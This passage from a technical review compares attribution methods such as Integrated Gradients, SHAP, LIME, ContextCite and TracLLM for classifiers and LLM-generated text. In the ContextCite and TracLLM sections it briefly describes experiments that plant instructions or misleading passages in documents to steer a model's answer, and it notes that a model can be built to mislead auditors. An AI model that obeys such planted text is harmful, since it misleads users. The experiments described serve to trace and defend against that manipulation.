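The measure was Kendall's tau, which compares how two methods order every possible pair of tokens:

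$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order} - \text{pairs in opposite orders}}{n(n-1)/2}$$

The rank correlation is 1 for identical rankings, 0 on average for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. The table shows how closely Integrated Gradients agrees with the other five methods on three of the datasets. Deep SHAP builds on DeepLIFT.

| Compared with Integrated Gradients | BiLSTM, SST2 | BiLSTM, IMDB | BiLSTM, SNLI | DistilBERT, SST2 | DistilBERT, IMDB | DistilBERT, SNLI |
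|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradientSHAP | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.39 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| Deep SHAP | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.22 | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| LIME | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.11 | 0.15 |
| Attention | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.16 |

Agreement between methods averaged 0.43 for the BiLSTM and 0.11 for DistilBERT, excluding attention and pairs with nearly the same algorithm, such as Integrated Gradients and GradientSHAP. Two methods therefore put a pair of tokens in the same order about 71 per cent of the time on the BiLSTM and 55 per cent on DistilBERT, compared with 50 per cent for unrelated rankings. Even GradientSHAP and Deep SHAP, which share the SHAP name, averaged only 0.28 with each other. Neely and colleagues did not test KernelSHAP.

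Kendall's tau may make these disagreements look worse than they are for a reader, because it gives every pair of tokens equal weight. Suppose two methods rank the same three words highest in a 25-word sentence, in the same order, and rank the other 22 in unrelated orders. Of the 300 pairs of words, 69 include at least one of the top three, and the methods agree on all of those. Among the other 231, agreements and disagreements cancel out on average, so tau averages 69/300, or 0.23. That is close to the 0.29 for LIME and Integrated Gradients on DistilBERT and SST2, so those two methods may have agreed on the words that stand out in a heat-map. Tau cannot distinguish this from weak agreement throughout the sentence.

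Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, looked at the top of the ranking separately. They trained an LSTM to sort news texts by topic and explained its predictions for 7,600 test texts with KernelSHAP, LIME, Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad, the plain gradient and gradient × input. Besides correlations over all the words, they computed four measures on the top 11 words, a quarter of the average text:

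- Feature agreement is the share of the top words that both methods choose.
- Rank agreement counts a shared word only if it has the same position in both rankings.
- Sign agreement counts a shared word only if both scores have the same sign.
- Signed rank agreement requires the same position and the same sign.

Rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. Krishna and colleagues interpret this as disagreement on over 90 per cent of the top words, but the measure is too strict to show that, because it counts a word only if it has the same position in both lists. If two methods have the same top 11 words in unrelated orders, on average one word has the same position in both, and rank agreement is 1/11, or 0.09. If one list has an extra word at the top that moves the others down one place, feature agreement is 10/11, or 0.91, but rank agreement is zero.

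Feature agreement is easier to interpret. It was 0.61 between the gradient and gradient × input methods, whereas choosing words at random from a 44-word text would give 0.25. Over all words, LIME's rank correlation with the other methods was between 0.4 and 0.6, and KernelSHAP's was between 0.2 and 0.4. Integrated Gradients agreed more closely with the other gradient methods than with LIME or KernelSHAP.

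These models are much smaller than current ones. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) also uses a small model, GPT-2 Small, and compares scores for its internal features instead of for words. Across 116 features, the rank correlations between SHAP, Integrated Gradients and another gradient method ranged from 0.42 to 0.80 when signs were ignored. The two gradient methods agreed strongly with each other and moderately with SHAP.

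### Repeated runs and retrained models

Some disagreement comes from random sampling. Comparing Integrated Gradients with GradientSHAP, which takes gradients at random points, gives a rough idea of how much. Neely and colleagues used the padding token as the baseline where a method needed one. If it was the only baseline for both methods, the two were estimating the same scores and should have differed mainly through sampling. On SST2, the tau between the two methods was 0.97 for the BiLSTM but 0.50 for DistilBERT, where they put a quarter of the token pairs in opposite orders.

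KernelSHAP scores can vary in the same way between runs on the same text. Suppose two words have true scores of 0.05 and 0.02, and each estimate has an independent standard error of 0.035, as in the earlier example with 100 random orders. A single run puts the words in the wrong order about 27 per cent of the time, and two runs give different orders about 40 per cent of the time. A word with a true score of 0.5 would rank above both in practically every run.

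Krishna and colleagues tried to remove sampling error as a source of disagreement by increasing the number of samples until the scores stopped changing much. By that criterion, KernelSHAP needed 3,000 samples for tabular loan data with 20 features, but only 500 for news texts averaging 44 words. The texts probably didn't need fewer samples than the loan data, so sampling error may explain part of KernelSHAP's low agreement with other methods. Running KernelSHAP twice on the same texts would have tested this directly.

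Retraining a model can also change the explanation, because the new model may rely on different words. In 2021, Zafar and colleagues compared explanations from two trained models and found overlaps that correspond to a feature agreement of roughly 0.79 for KernelSHAP and 0.72 for Integrated Gradients. Both are higher than the 0.61 between gradient and gradient × input on a single model, although the models and datasets differ. Changing the method may therefore alter a heat-map more than retraining the classifier does.

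### What disagreement proves

Two methods can disagree even when both are computed correctly. For a model that outputs $3x_1 + x_2$, with the input at (1, 5) and the baseline at (0, 0), the gradient ranks $x_1$ first, with scores of 3 and 1, because a small change in $x_1$ has three times the effect of an equal change in $x_2$. Integrated Gradients ranks $x_2$ first, with scores of 3 and 5, because $x_2$ accounts for more of the difference from the baseline output. Both rankings are correct, and an experiment on the model could favour one only after the researcher had chosen whether to measure sensitivity to small changes or contribution to the difference from the baseline output.

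Krishna and colleagues' results on tabular data about defendants and loan applicants follow this pattern. The gradient agreed closely with SmoothGrad, and gradient × input agreed closely with Integrated Gradients, but the gradient and Integrated Gradients disagreed strongly. On photographs, KernelSHAP and LIME both scored the same regions by removing them, and their rank correlation was 0.90.

Sarpong and Commey conclude that asking which of two conflicting explanations is correct is usually ill-posed, because the answer depends on which axioms one prefers. This is true of the linear model, but many users have a more definite question. For example, a developer who suspects that a classifier judges films by the names in them can replace "eastwood" with other names and run the classifier again. When researchers planted a token that decided the label, a method that ranked it near the bottom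 failed to find it, whatever axioms the method satisfied.

Agreement between methods doesn't prove that an explanation is faithful either. Some researchers have treated a higher correlation with Integrated Gradients or a similar method as evidence that a new explanation is faithful. Chaszczewicz points out that this assumes one of the methods is already nearly ideal. Neely and colleagues add that several rankings of words may be equally faithful. For instance, if two words together make one sentence contradict another, there may be no fact about which matters more.

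Methods can also agree because they share a flaw. In the planted-cue tests on BERT, Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline and gradient × input missed the cue equally often, so a developer who used one to confirm the other would have learned almost nothing. SHAP and Integrated Gradients also both failed on GPT-2 Small when an edit removed a signal. Sarpong and Commey note that someone can deliberately build a model whose scores mislead an auditor.

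Agreement between methods that work differently is still some evidence that their scores are right, because such methods are less likely to make the same mistake. KernelSHAP runs the model on texts with some words removed or replaced, while Integrated Gradients runs it on embedding vectors that lie between those of a baseline and those of the actual text. If both rank "superb" far above every other word, the ranking is probably not just a result of how the model handles the altered texts. It still needs checking if an important decision depends on it.

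### How practitioners choose

Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 said they almost always use several methods to explain a prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. They judged disagreement mainly by the top features, their order and their signs. All but one thought the sizes of scores from different methods were not comparable. One interviewee described two explanations of a refused loan in which a bankruptcy counted towards the refusal in one and against it in the other.

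After using interviews to establish what counts as disagreement, Krishna and colleagues ran a separate online study of how 25 researchers and practitioners resolve it. Each participant compared five pairs of explanations of a neural network's predictions. The network used seven facts about a defendant to predict whether COMPAS, a risk-scoring algorithm, rated the defendant at high or low risk of reoffending. When participants thought two explanations disagreed, they chose KernelSHAP in 67 per cent of the cases where it was one of the pair, and gradient × input in only 7 per cent.

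Their reasons had little to do with the model. In 33 per cent of cases, participants preferred a method for its theory, its stability or how recently it was published. One called Integrated Gradients more rigorous than SmoothGrad because of its paper and axioms, although SmoothGrad did better in most of Ding and Koehn's grammar tests. In 32 per cent, participants chose the explanation that better matched their intuition. This is a judgement of plausibility, but Basu and Chakraborty found almost no correlation between an explanation's agreement with human annotators and its results on deletion tests. In another 23 per cent, participants said that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data, a reason that would not help them choose a method for text.

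Fourteen participants said they met such conflicts in their own work. Seven of them relied on personal rules of thumb, five had no way of resolving the conflict, and two suggested measuring faithfulness. The paper's headline figure, that 86 per cent used arbitrary heuristics or did not know what to do, therefore refers to 12 people.

### Whether highlights help people predict a model

An explanation that helps someone understand a classifier should make them better at predicting its outputs. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested this with 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. The students predicted how classifiers would label film reviews and rows from a table of personal data used to estimate income. The study tested LIME, which resembles KernelSHAP, and four other kinds of explanation, but not Integrated Gradients or SHAP.

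Students did two tasks. In one, they studied 16 examples with the model's predictions, predicted its outputs for new examples, then studied the same 16 with explanations and repeated their predictions. In the other, they saw a text and the model's output for it, and predicted the output for an altered version, first without an explanation of the original prediction and then with one. The model had misclassified half the examples, so students could not succeed by giving their own judgments of the reviews.

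Before seeing explanations, students were right about 63 per cent of the time on film reviews. LIME raised this by 1 percentage point (95 per cent confidence interval about −9 to +11), which is compatible with no benefit, a moderate benefit or moderate harm. On the income data, LIME raised accuracy by 11 points (interval about 2 to 20). This result is clearer but still calls for some caution, because only two of the study's 20 comparisons were statistically significant, and chance alone would produce about one.

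In one example, the classifier rated "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive, but its prediction changed to negative when "bittersweet" was replaced with "teary", "rich" with "vibrant" and "human" with "devoid". LIME had given the original words weights below 0.04, so nothing in its explanation suggested that changing three of them would change the prediction. LIME had tested the effect of removing words, which does not show how the model responds to a new word such as "devoid". Across all the explanation methods, only 7 of 13 responses were correct.

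Students also rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed the reasons for a prediction. LIME had the highest average rating on text, 4.8, even though it had no measurable benefit. On text, a rating of 5 rather than 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points, so the ratings were at best a weak guide to whether an explanation helped.

### How people read the colours

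A reader can misjudge even a faithful heat-map. In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) showed people sentences with coloured words and asked them to rate how important one of the words was to the model, from 1 to 7. In two of the three studies, the colours represented random scores, so that the score would be unrelated to the word. In the third, they represented Integrated Gradients scores for a sentiment classifier.

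| Study | Scores | Participants | Ratings | Text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schuff and colleagues, English | random | 50 | 7,500 | reviews |
| Schuff and colleagues, German | random | 25 | 3,750 | sentences for fact-checking |
| Schuff and colleagues, three displays | Integrated Gradients | 60 | 9,000 | reviews |
| Jacovi and colleagues | random | 64 | about 9,600 | Wikipedia sentences |
| Jacovi and colleagues | SHAP | 36 | about 5,400 | Wikipedia sentences |

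Word length affected the ratings in all three studies by Schuff and colleagues. In the English study with random scores, ratings rose with length up to about eight letters and then fell. A longer word has a larger coloured area, which probably explains the rise. Words with strong positive or negative sentiment also got higher ratings than their colours justified, as if participants were partly reporting what would have influenced them. One participant gave a red full stop a 3, explaining that they could not see why it would be important. But if a model does rely on full stops, that is a fault a developer would want a heat-map to reveal.

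These distortions were small compared with the effect of the colour itself. The effects Schuff and colleagues report do not convert directly into points on the 7-point scale, but as a rough comparison, the test statistic in the English study was 729 for colour and 4 for word length. Participants mostly read the heat-map as intended, and word length is likely to matter mainly when two colours are similar.

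Replacing the colours with a bar chart removed the effect of word length, since every word's bar had the same width. A word's rank within its sentence still had an effect, so people were still judging each score partly by comparison with the others.

Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023), in *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, tested whether the colour of "New" changes how important "York" seems. They ran one experiment with random scores and one with SHAP values for BART, a language model used here as a fact-checker. In both, word length again affected how important a word seemed, and so did neighbouring words. With random scores, a word tended to seem more important if the word before it had a stronger colour and the two formed a common phrase. If the neighbouring words were unrelated, a strongly coloured neighbour tended to make a word seem less important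 by contrast.

With SHAP values, the influence within phrases came instead from the word on the right. Jacovi and colleagues suggest this is because neighbouring SHAP values depend on each other, whereas random scores do not. The evidence that neighbours matter is therefore stronger than the evidence for any particular direction. The effects were also weak, with test statistics of at most 1.5 in the random-score experiment, compared with 581 for colour.

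Reading "New York" as a unit can be reasonable. When a model responds to a whole name, such as "Hong Kong", any split of the credit between its words is partly arbitrary. A single score for the phrase avoids that split and keeps the colour of one word from influencing how readers interpret the other.

*CafGa* (Boyle, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that lets users choose such groups themselves. Participants in the study found the resulting explanations more useful than those from two automatic methods, one of them SHAP's Partition explainer. This finding concerns perceived usefulness, and the students' ratings of LIME are a reason to test separately whether choosing the groups helps people predict what the model will do.

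## Scores for text generated by large language models

A classifier gives one probability or logit per class, but a chatbot computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary each time it writes a token. A 100-token answer from a vocabulary of 100,000 involves ten million probabilities. Integrated Gradients and SHAP explain one number at a time, so the user has to decide which number represents the answer.

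### Choosing what to explain

Users can explain the probability of a single token, the probability of a whole answer, or the contrast between two answers (the difference between their log-probabilities). The choice can change which words get credit. Suppose the prompt is "Name a red fruit" and the model answers "apple". The table gives invented probabilities for two answers when "red" and "fruit" are present or masked.

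| Words present | "apple" | "banana" |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| "red" | 0.004 | 0.0005 |
| "fruit" | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| both | 0.4 | 0.05 |

The word "fruit" makes "apple" 100 times as probable, and "red" makes it four times as probable. These effects add on the log scale, so the Shapley values for the log-probability of "apple" are 4.6 for "fruit" and 1.4 for "red". But "fruit" also makes "banana" 100 times as probable, while "red" halves its probability. For the difference in log-probability between "apple" and "banana", "fruit" therefore scores 0 and "red" scores 2.1. Both sets of scores are correct, but the first explains why the model produced "apple" rather than any other word, and the second explains why it produced "apple" rather than "banana".

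The probability of an answer of several tokens is the product of the tokens' probabilities, each conditioned on the tokens before it. The answer's log-probability is therefore the sum of the tokens' log-probabilities, and by linearity a word's score for the whole answer is the sum of its scores for the individual tokens.

Each token the model generates becomes part of the input for the next one. Suppose the model answers "An apple". Once it has generated "An", the next word can't be "banana". If deleting "red" from the prompt lowers the probability of "An" from 0.6 to 0.3, and that of "apple" after "An" from 0.9 to 0.6, the log-probability of the answer falls by 1.10. Of this, 0.69 comes from "An" and 0.41 from "apple", so explaining "apple" alone misses nearly two-thirds of the effect of "red".

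*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) lets the user select one statement from a response. It varies the documents in the prompt and keeps fixed everything the model wrote before the statement. This can hide the source of a repeated claim. If the model has already written that a coating turns blue, deleting the source document may hardly affect a later sentence that mentions the blue coating, because the model can copy the colour from its own answer.

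A different drawback of explaining a whole answer is that it contains more than the user asked about. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) uses a prompt that asks what colour a coating turns when heated. The model answers that the coating turns blue when heated above 400 degrees. If the colour and the temperature had come from different documents, both documents would receive credit for the answer's probability. Someone interested only in the colour should explain "blue", or the contrast between "blue" and another colour.

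### The cost of long prompts

A prompt of 1,000 tokens has about $10^{301}$ subsets, so nobody can compute its exact Shapley values by running the model on each one. Integrated Gradients instead requires a backward pass, the calculation that produces gradients, at every step along the path for each output explained. With 50 steps, explaining the log-probability of a whole 200-token answer takes 50 backward passes, while making a separate heat-map for each token takes 10,000. *Towards Transparent AI* (Palikhe, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a survey of explanation methods for language models, describes Integrated Gradients as difficult to apply directly to these models because of their size. Basu and Chakraborty left the method out of their main ICE experiment because of its memory use.

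The usual way to reduce the computation needed for Shapley values is to score sentences or passages instead of tokens. Twelve passages have only 4,096 subsets to evaluate. But a 10,000-word document split into 100-word passages has 100 of them, so longer prompts still require sampling or another approximation. The scores also don't show which words within a passage mattered.

### TokenSHAP

*TokenSHAP* (Horovicz and Goldshmidt, 2024) compares the texts of whole answers, so it doesn't require choosing a probability to explain. The method deletes some of the prompt's tokens, generates a new answer, and measures its similarity to the original one. As in *TabSHAP*, a token's score is the average similarity with the token present minus the average without it. These averages cover every prompt that lacks exactly one token and a random sample of prompts with other deletions.

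Scoring the similarity between two answers works with a model that returns only text. However, the measure compares the answers' words, giving more weight to rarer ones. "The drug is safe" and "The drug is unsafe" share three of their four words, so with equal weights their similarity is 0.75, although the advice is opposite. Two answers that give the same advice in different words could have a similarity near zero.

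The scores are therefore not quite Shapley values either. In the earlier "not half bad" example, where the logit is 1 only if all three words are present, this formula would give each word 1/4 instead of 1/3, even if it used every subset. Horovicz and Goldshmidt also try the method without random subsets. Each token is then absent from exactly one prompt, and the ranking is the same as when tokens are deleted one at a time.

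Horovicz and Goldshmidt tested TokenSHAP by inserting random words into prompts from the Alpaca dataset. A good method should give these words lower scores than the original ones. The average gap was 0.033 for TokenSHAP and 0.019 when the language model Llama 3 rated the words. Randomly assigned scores had a gap of 0.017, although it should be about zero. Chance or the way the scores were scaled could therefore account for much of TokenSHAP's result. They also claim closer agreement with human judgements but report no experiment with people.

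### ContextCite

Cohen-Wang and colleagues keep the original answer fixed and measure how its probability changes, so the model does not have to generate a new answer for each measurement.

1. Delete a random half, on average, of the sentences in the prompt's documents, and compute the probability of the original statement. Repeat this for 32 to 256 random selections.
2. Convert each probability to a logit.
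3. Fit a linear regression that predicts the logit from which sentences are present, with a penalty that sets small weights to zero. The remaining weights are the scores.

The penalty allows fewer runs than there are sentences. In an example about the weather in Antarctica, 32 runs were enough for a document of 98 sentences. Two sentences accounted for most of the answer, and the effect of deleting both was close to the sum of their separate effects, so a linear formula fitted well.

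ContextCite resembles LIME and KernelSHAP, but it samples all subsets with equal probability, so it approximates a different quantity from the Shapley value. Without the penalty, and with every subset included, it would give each word of "not half bad" a score of 1/4, as TokenSHAP's formula does. If an answer depends on ten sentences together, a random subset contains all ten only about once in 1,000 runs, so a few dozen runs would probably never include all of them at once.

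The evaluation of ContextCite used Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini on up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets, which covered questions about Wikipedia articles, questions that require several documents, and summaries of news stories. One test measured how far the answer's log-probability fell when the highest-scoring one, three or five sentences were removed. The other measured how well the scores predicted the effects of deleting random sets of sentences. With only 32 runs, ContextCite consistently matched or beat attention weights, gradient norms, text similarity and the deletion of one sentence at a time. However, ContextCite fits its scores to random deletions like those in the second test, which gives it the same built-in advantage that KernelSHAP has in deletion tests. The main comparisons did not include SHAP or Integrated Gradients.

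Cohen-Wang and colleagues also planted instructions in documents to change the model's answer, so the cause of the change was known. ContextCite ranked the planted text first more than 95 per cent of the time.

### Several passages that support the same answer

A harder test uses several planted passages, each enough to produce the answer. In *TracLLM*, Wang, Zou and colleagues (2025) inserted the same misleading text at five random places in each of 100 long documents per dataset. They divided the documents into 100-word passages and asked each method to find the five passages most responsible for the answer of Llama 3.1 8B. The table gives the average time per answer and the precision, which is the share of selected passages that contained planted text. Documents averaged about 11,000 words in MuSiQue, a set of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, and about 18,000 in NarrativeQA, a set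 of questions about stories.

| Method | MuSiQue precision | MuSiQue seconds | NarrativeQA precision | NarrativeQA seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting one passage at a time | 0.17 | 192 | 0.21 | 464 |
| ContextCite, 500 runs | 0.72 | 411 | 0.78 | 648 |
| Shapley values, 5 random orders | 0.68 | 456 | 0.71 | 1,043 |
| Shapley values, 20 random orders | 0.95 | 1,876 | 0.93 | 4,280 |
| TracLLM | 0.94 | 404 | 0.96 | 645 |
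| Running each passage alone | 0.94 | 4 | 0.95 | 5 |

Deleting one passage worked poorly because the model still gave the same answer using the other four copies. Shapley values handle this better, since some of the subsets contain only one copy. Their precision on MuSiQue rose from 0.68 to 0.95 when the number of random orders increased from 5 to 20, so sampling error had caused most of the mistakes. But with 20 orders, each answer took over half an hour on MuSiQue and over an hour on NarrativeQA, using a server with four graphics cards.

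TracLLM reduces the time by searching through groups of passages. It scores a handful of large groups, keeps the five best, splits each in half and repeats until each group contains one passage. The search never returns to a discarded group, so it can lose an important passage whose group scores badly. Wang and colleagues prove that with exact Shapley values the search finds every responsible passage if the answer appears only when all of those passages are present, or if any one of them is enough to produce it, but many real answers will fit neither case.

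The method lacks some properties of Shapley values, a tradeoff made to improve its rankings. It averages only the largest 20 per cent of a group's contributions, on the grounds that most of the others carry little information. It also takes the highest score from several attribution methods. The final scores no longer add up to the change in the output, and a passage that usually lowers the answer's probability can still score highly if it sometimes raises it.

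Running each passage alone was about as accurate as TracLLM in the table and took about one-hundredth of the time. This worked because one copy was enough to produce the planted answer. Wang and colleagues also tested GPT-4o-mini with two passages that produced the answer only together. In that test, running passages alone found 14 per cent of the responsible passages, while TracLLM found 95 per cent. Their comparison includes a gradient method, which had a precision of 0.06 on MuSiQue, but that method adds up the sizes of plain gradients, so its score is weak evidence about Integrated Gradients.

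### Faster approximations

*TokenShapley* (2025), a different method from TokenSHAP, reduces computation by explaining a nearest-neighbour model instead of the original language model. The nearest-neighbour model stores stretches of text with the token that followed each one and predicts new tokens from similar stretches. Shapley values for this kind of model can be computed in time that does not grow exponentially with the number of examples. The scores describe the original language model only to the extent that the two models make predictions in the same way.

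Other methods try to predict the result of deleting each passage without doing all the deletions. According to Liaw and colleagues, AttriBoT, a 2025 method by Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, reuses stored computations, scores groups before their members and substitutes a cheaper model for the original. Liaw and colleagues instead fade passages out gradually, by reducing the attention that the model gives them. If $z$ is 0 for a fully present passage and 1 for a deleted one, the output can be written as a series

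$$\phi(z) = \phi(0) + a_1z + a_2z^2 + a_3z^3 + \cdots$$

The first coefficient, $a_1$, is the gradient, and one backward pass computes it exactly for every passage. The gradient alone predicts the effect of deletions poorly when the output is saturated, so the method estimates the later coefficients from derivatives in random directions. Under an assumption that Liaw and colleagues call stability, the coefficients of the full series, including those for combinations of passages, shrink so fast that the method can ignore all but the first few terms. The number of model runs then depends on the required accuracy, not on the number of passages. Liaw and colleagues also prove that no method with the same kind of access can do substantially better in the worst case.

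There is still little evidence that real language models are stable. Liaw and colleagues tested one prompt of 12 passages on Llama-3.2-1B. They measured the effect of the passage that contained the answer by deleting it, and found that the estimated coefficients for the other eleven shrank over the first four terms. They describe the experiment as a proof of concept and note that deleting each of the 12 passages in turn might be faster at this size. Even a perfect estimate of single deletions would fail on the five planted copies, because single deletions themselves failed there.

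### SHAP and Integrated Gradients on a model's internal features

None of these experiments tests Integrated Gradients on generated text. The earlier study of GPT-2 Small's internal features, *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026), does compare Integrated Gradients with SHAP. Xie and Al-Moubayed used a sparse autoencoder to split the activations in one layer into 32,768 features, then trained a linear classifier and a small neural network to predict the sentiment of film reviews from those features.

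Xie and Al-Moubayed used SHAP and Integrated Gradients to explain the classifiers. To measure each feature's causal effect, they increased it inside GPT-2 and recorded the change in the next-word logit for "wonderful" relative to that for "awful". They did this for 116 features that the linear classifier used and that were active in at least 5 per cent of sentences. They compared the effects with attribution scores averaged over 2,000 sentences.

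| Classifier | Method | Correlation with size of effect | Correlation with direction of effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | SHAP and Integrated Gradients | 0.256 | −0.054 |
| Neural network | SHAP | 0.279 | −0.157 |
| Neural network | Integrated Gradients | 0.278 | −0.046 |

The correlations with size are modest but statistically significant after correction for the number of tests, while none of the correlations with direction is significant. When Xie and Al-Moubayed repeated the comparison on ten random sets of 20 features, no result remained significant after correction, though sets of 20 are too small to reliably detect correlations this modest.

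The two methods share a row because they always give the same scores for a linear model. If the output is $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \cdots + b$, the gradient for feature $i$ is $w_i$ everywhere, so Integrated Gradients gives it a score of $w_i(x_i - x'_i)$. Moving the feature from its baseline value $x'_i$ to its actual value $x_i$ changes the output by this amount whichever other features are present, so this is also its Shapley value. For example, a feature with a weight of 2 that rises from 0.2 to 0.7 scores 1 under both methods. SHAP with random replacement also matches Integrated Gradients if the Integrated Gradients baseline is the average of the replacement values. Comparing the scores on a linear model is therefore a way to check the software, but perfect agreement there isn't evidence that either method is faithful.

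In the linear case, the scores probably fail to show the direction of the effects because they are averaged. A feature's average score is its weight multiplied by the difference between its mean activation in the 2,000 sentences and its mean activation in 100 reference sentences. Both sets come from the same collection of reviews, so chance largely determines whether this difference is positive or negative. The linear classifier's weights alone had a correlation of 0.410 with the direction of the effects.

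Scores for single sentences avoid this problem. Xie and Al-Moubayed tested SHAP on 100 sentences, this time by setting features to zero. Among the features active in a sentence, the average correlation between a feature's score and the direction of its effect was 0.144 for the linear classifier and 0.094 for the neural network. These correlations are weak, though better than the −0.311 and −0.438 for the averaged scores.

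This setting differs from scoring input words in two ways. The features are numbers from the middle of the network, and many may not correspond to any one word. The scores also explain a separate classifier, while the interventions measure GPT-2's own predictions. A score can be faithful to the classifier and still predict GPT-2's behaviour badly if the feature affects the classifier and GPT-2's next-word predictions differently.

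### Use by a developer

In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Guide Labs describes attribution as a built-in function of its model Steerling-8B. According to the company, users can select any group of generated tokens and trace it to prompt tokens, human-readable concepts and training data. They can then strengthen or suppress a concept and see how the output changes.

The concept scores have a stronger guarantee than scores for prompt tokens. Just before the model's output layer, each logit is an exact sum of contributions from the concepts and a remainder, so the argument about linear models applies to that part of the network. A prompt token affects the output through all the nonlinear layers below, where attribution methods can disagree. Guide Labs is reporting on its own product, so its account is not an independent check of the scores.

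Wang and colleagues give an example of how such tools could help investigate a mistake in someone else's product. Google's AI Overviews once suggested adding glue to pizza sauce because its source material included a joke from Reddit. Wang and colleagues report that TracLLM can identify such joke comments, which a developer could then remove or filter out.

### Editing the prompt

As with a classifier, editing the input is usually a better way to answer a specific question than computing a score. In the coating example, someone who suspects that the model took the colour from a particular passage can change "blue" to "green" there and run the model again. If the answer becomes "green", the model used the passage. If it stays "blue", the colour came from somewhere else, perhaps another passage or the model's training. A high score for the passage would not show whether the model took the colour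 from it or only used it to identify the topic.

Many chatbots choose tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities, so the same prompt can produce different answers, and a change in the answer after an edit may not be due to the edit. To account for this, a user can turn off the randomness, compare the probability of one fixed answer before and after the edit, or run each version several times. The edit also has to cover every copy of the information. In the experiment with five planted passages, changing only one would have wrongly suggested that it had no influence.

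Scores are more useful when the user doesn't yet know what to edit. Testing every pair of sentences in a 98-sentence document takes 4,753 runs, while ContextCite used 32 runs to pick out two sentences in its example. One more run with both sentences deleted then shows directly whether the answer depends on them.
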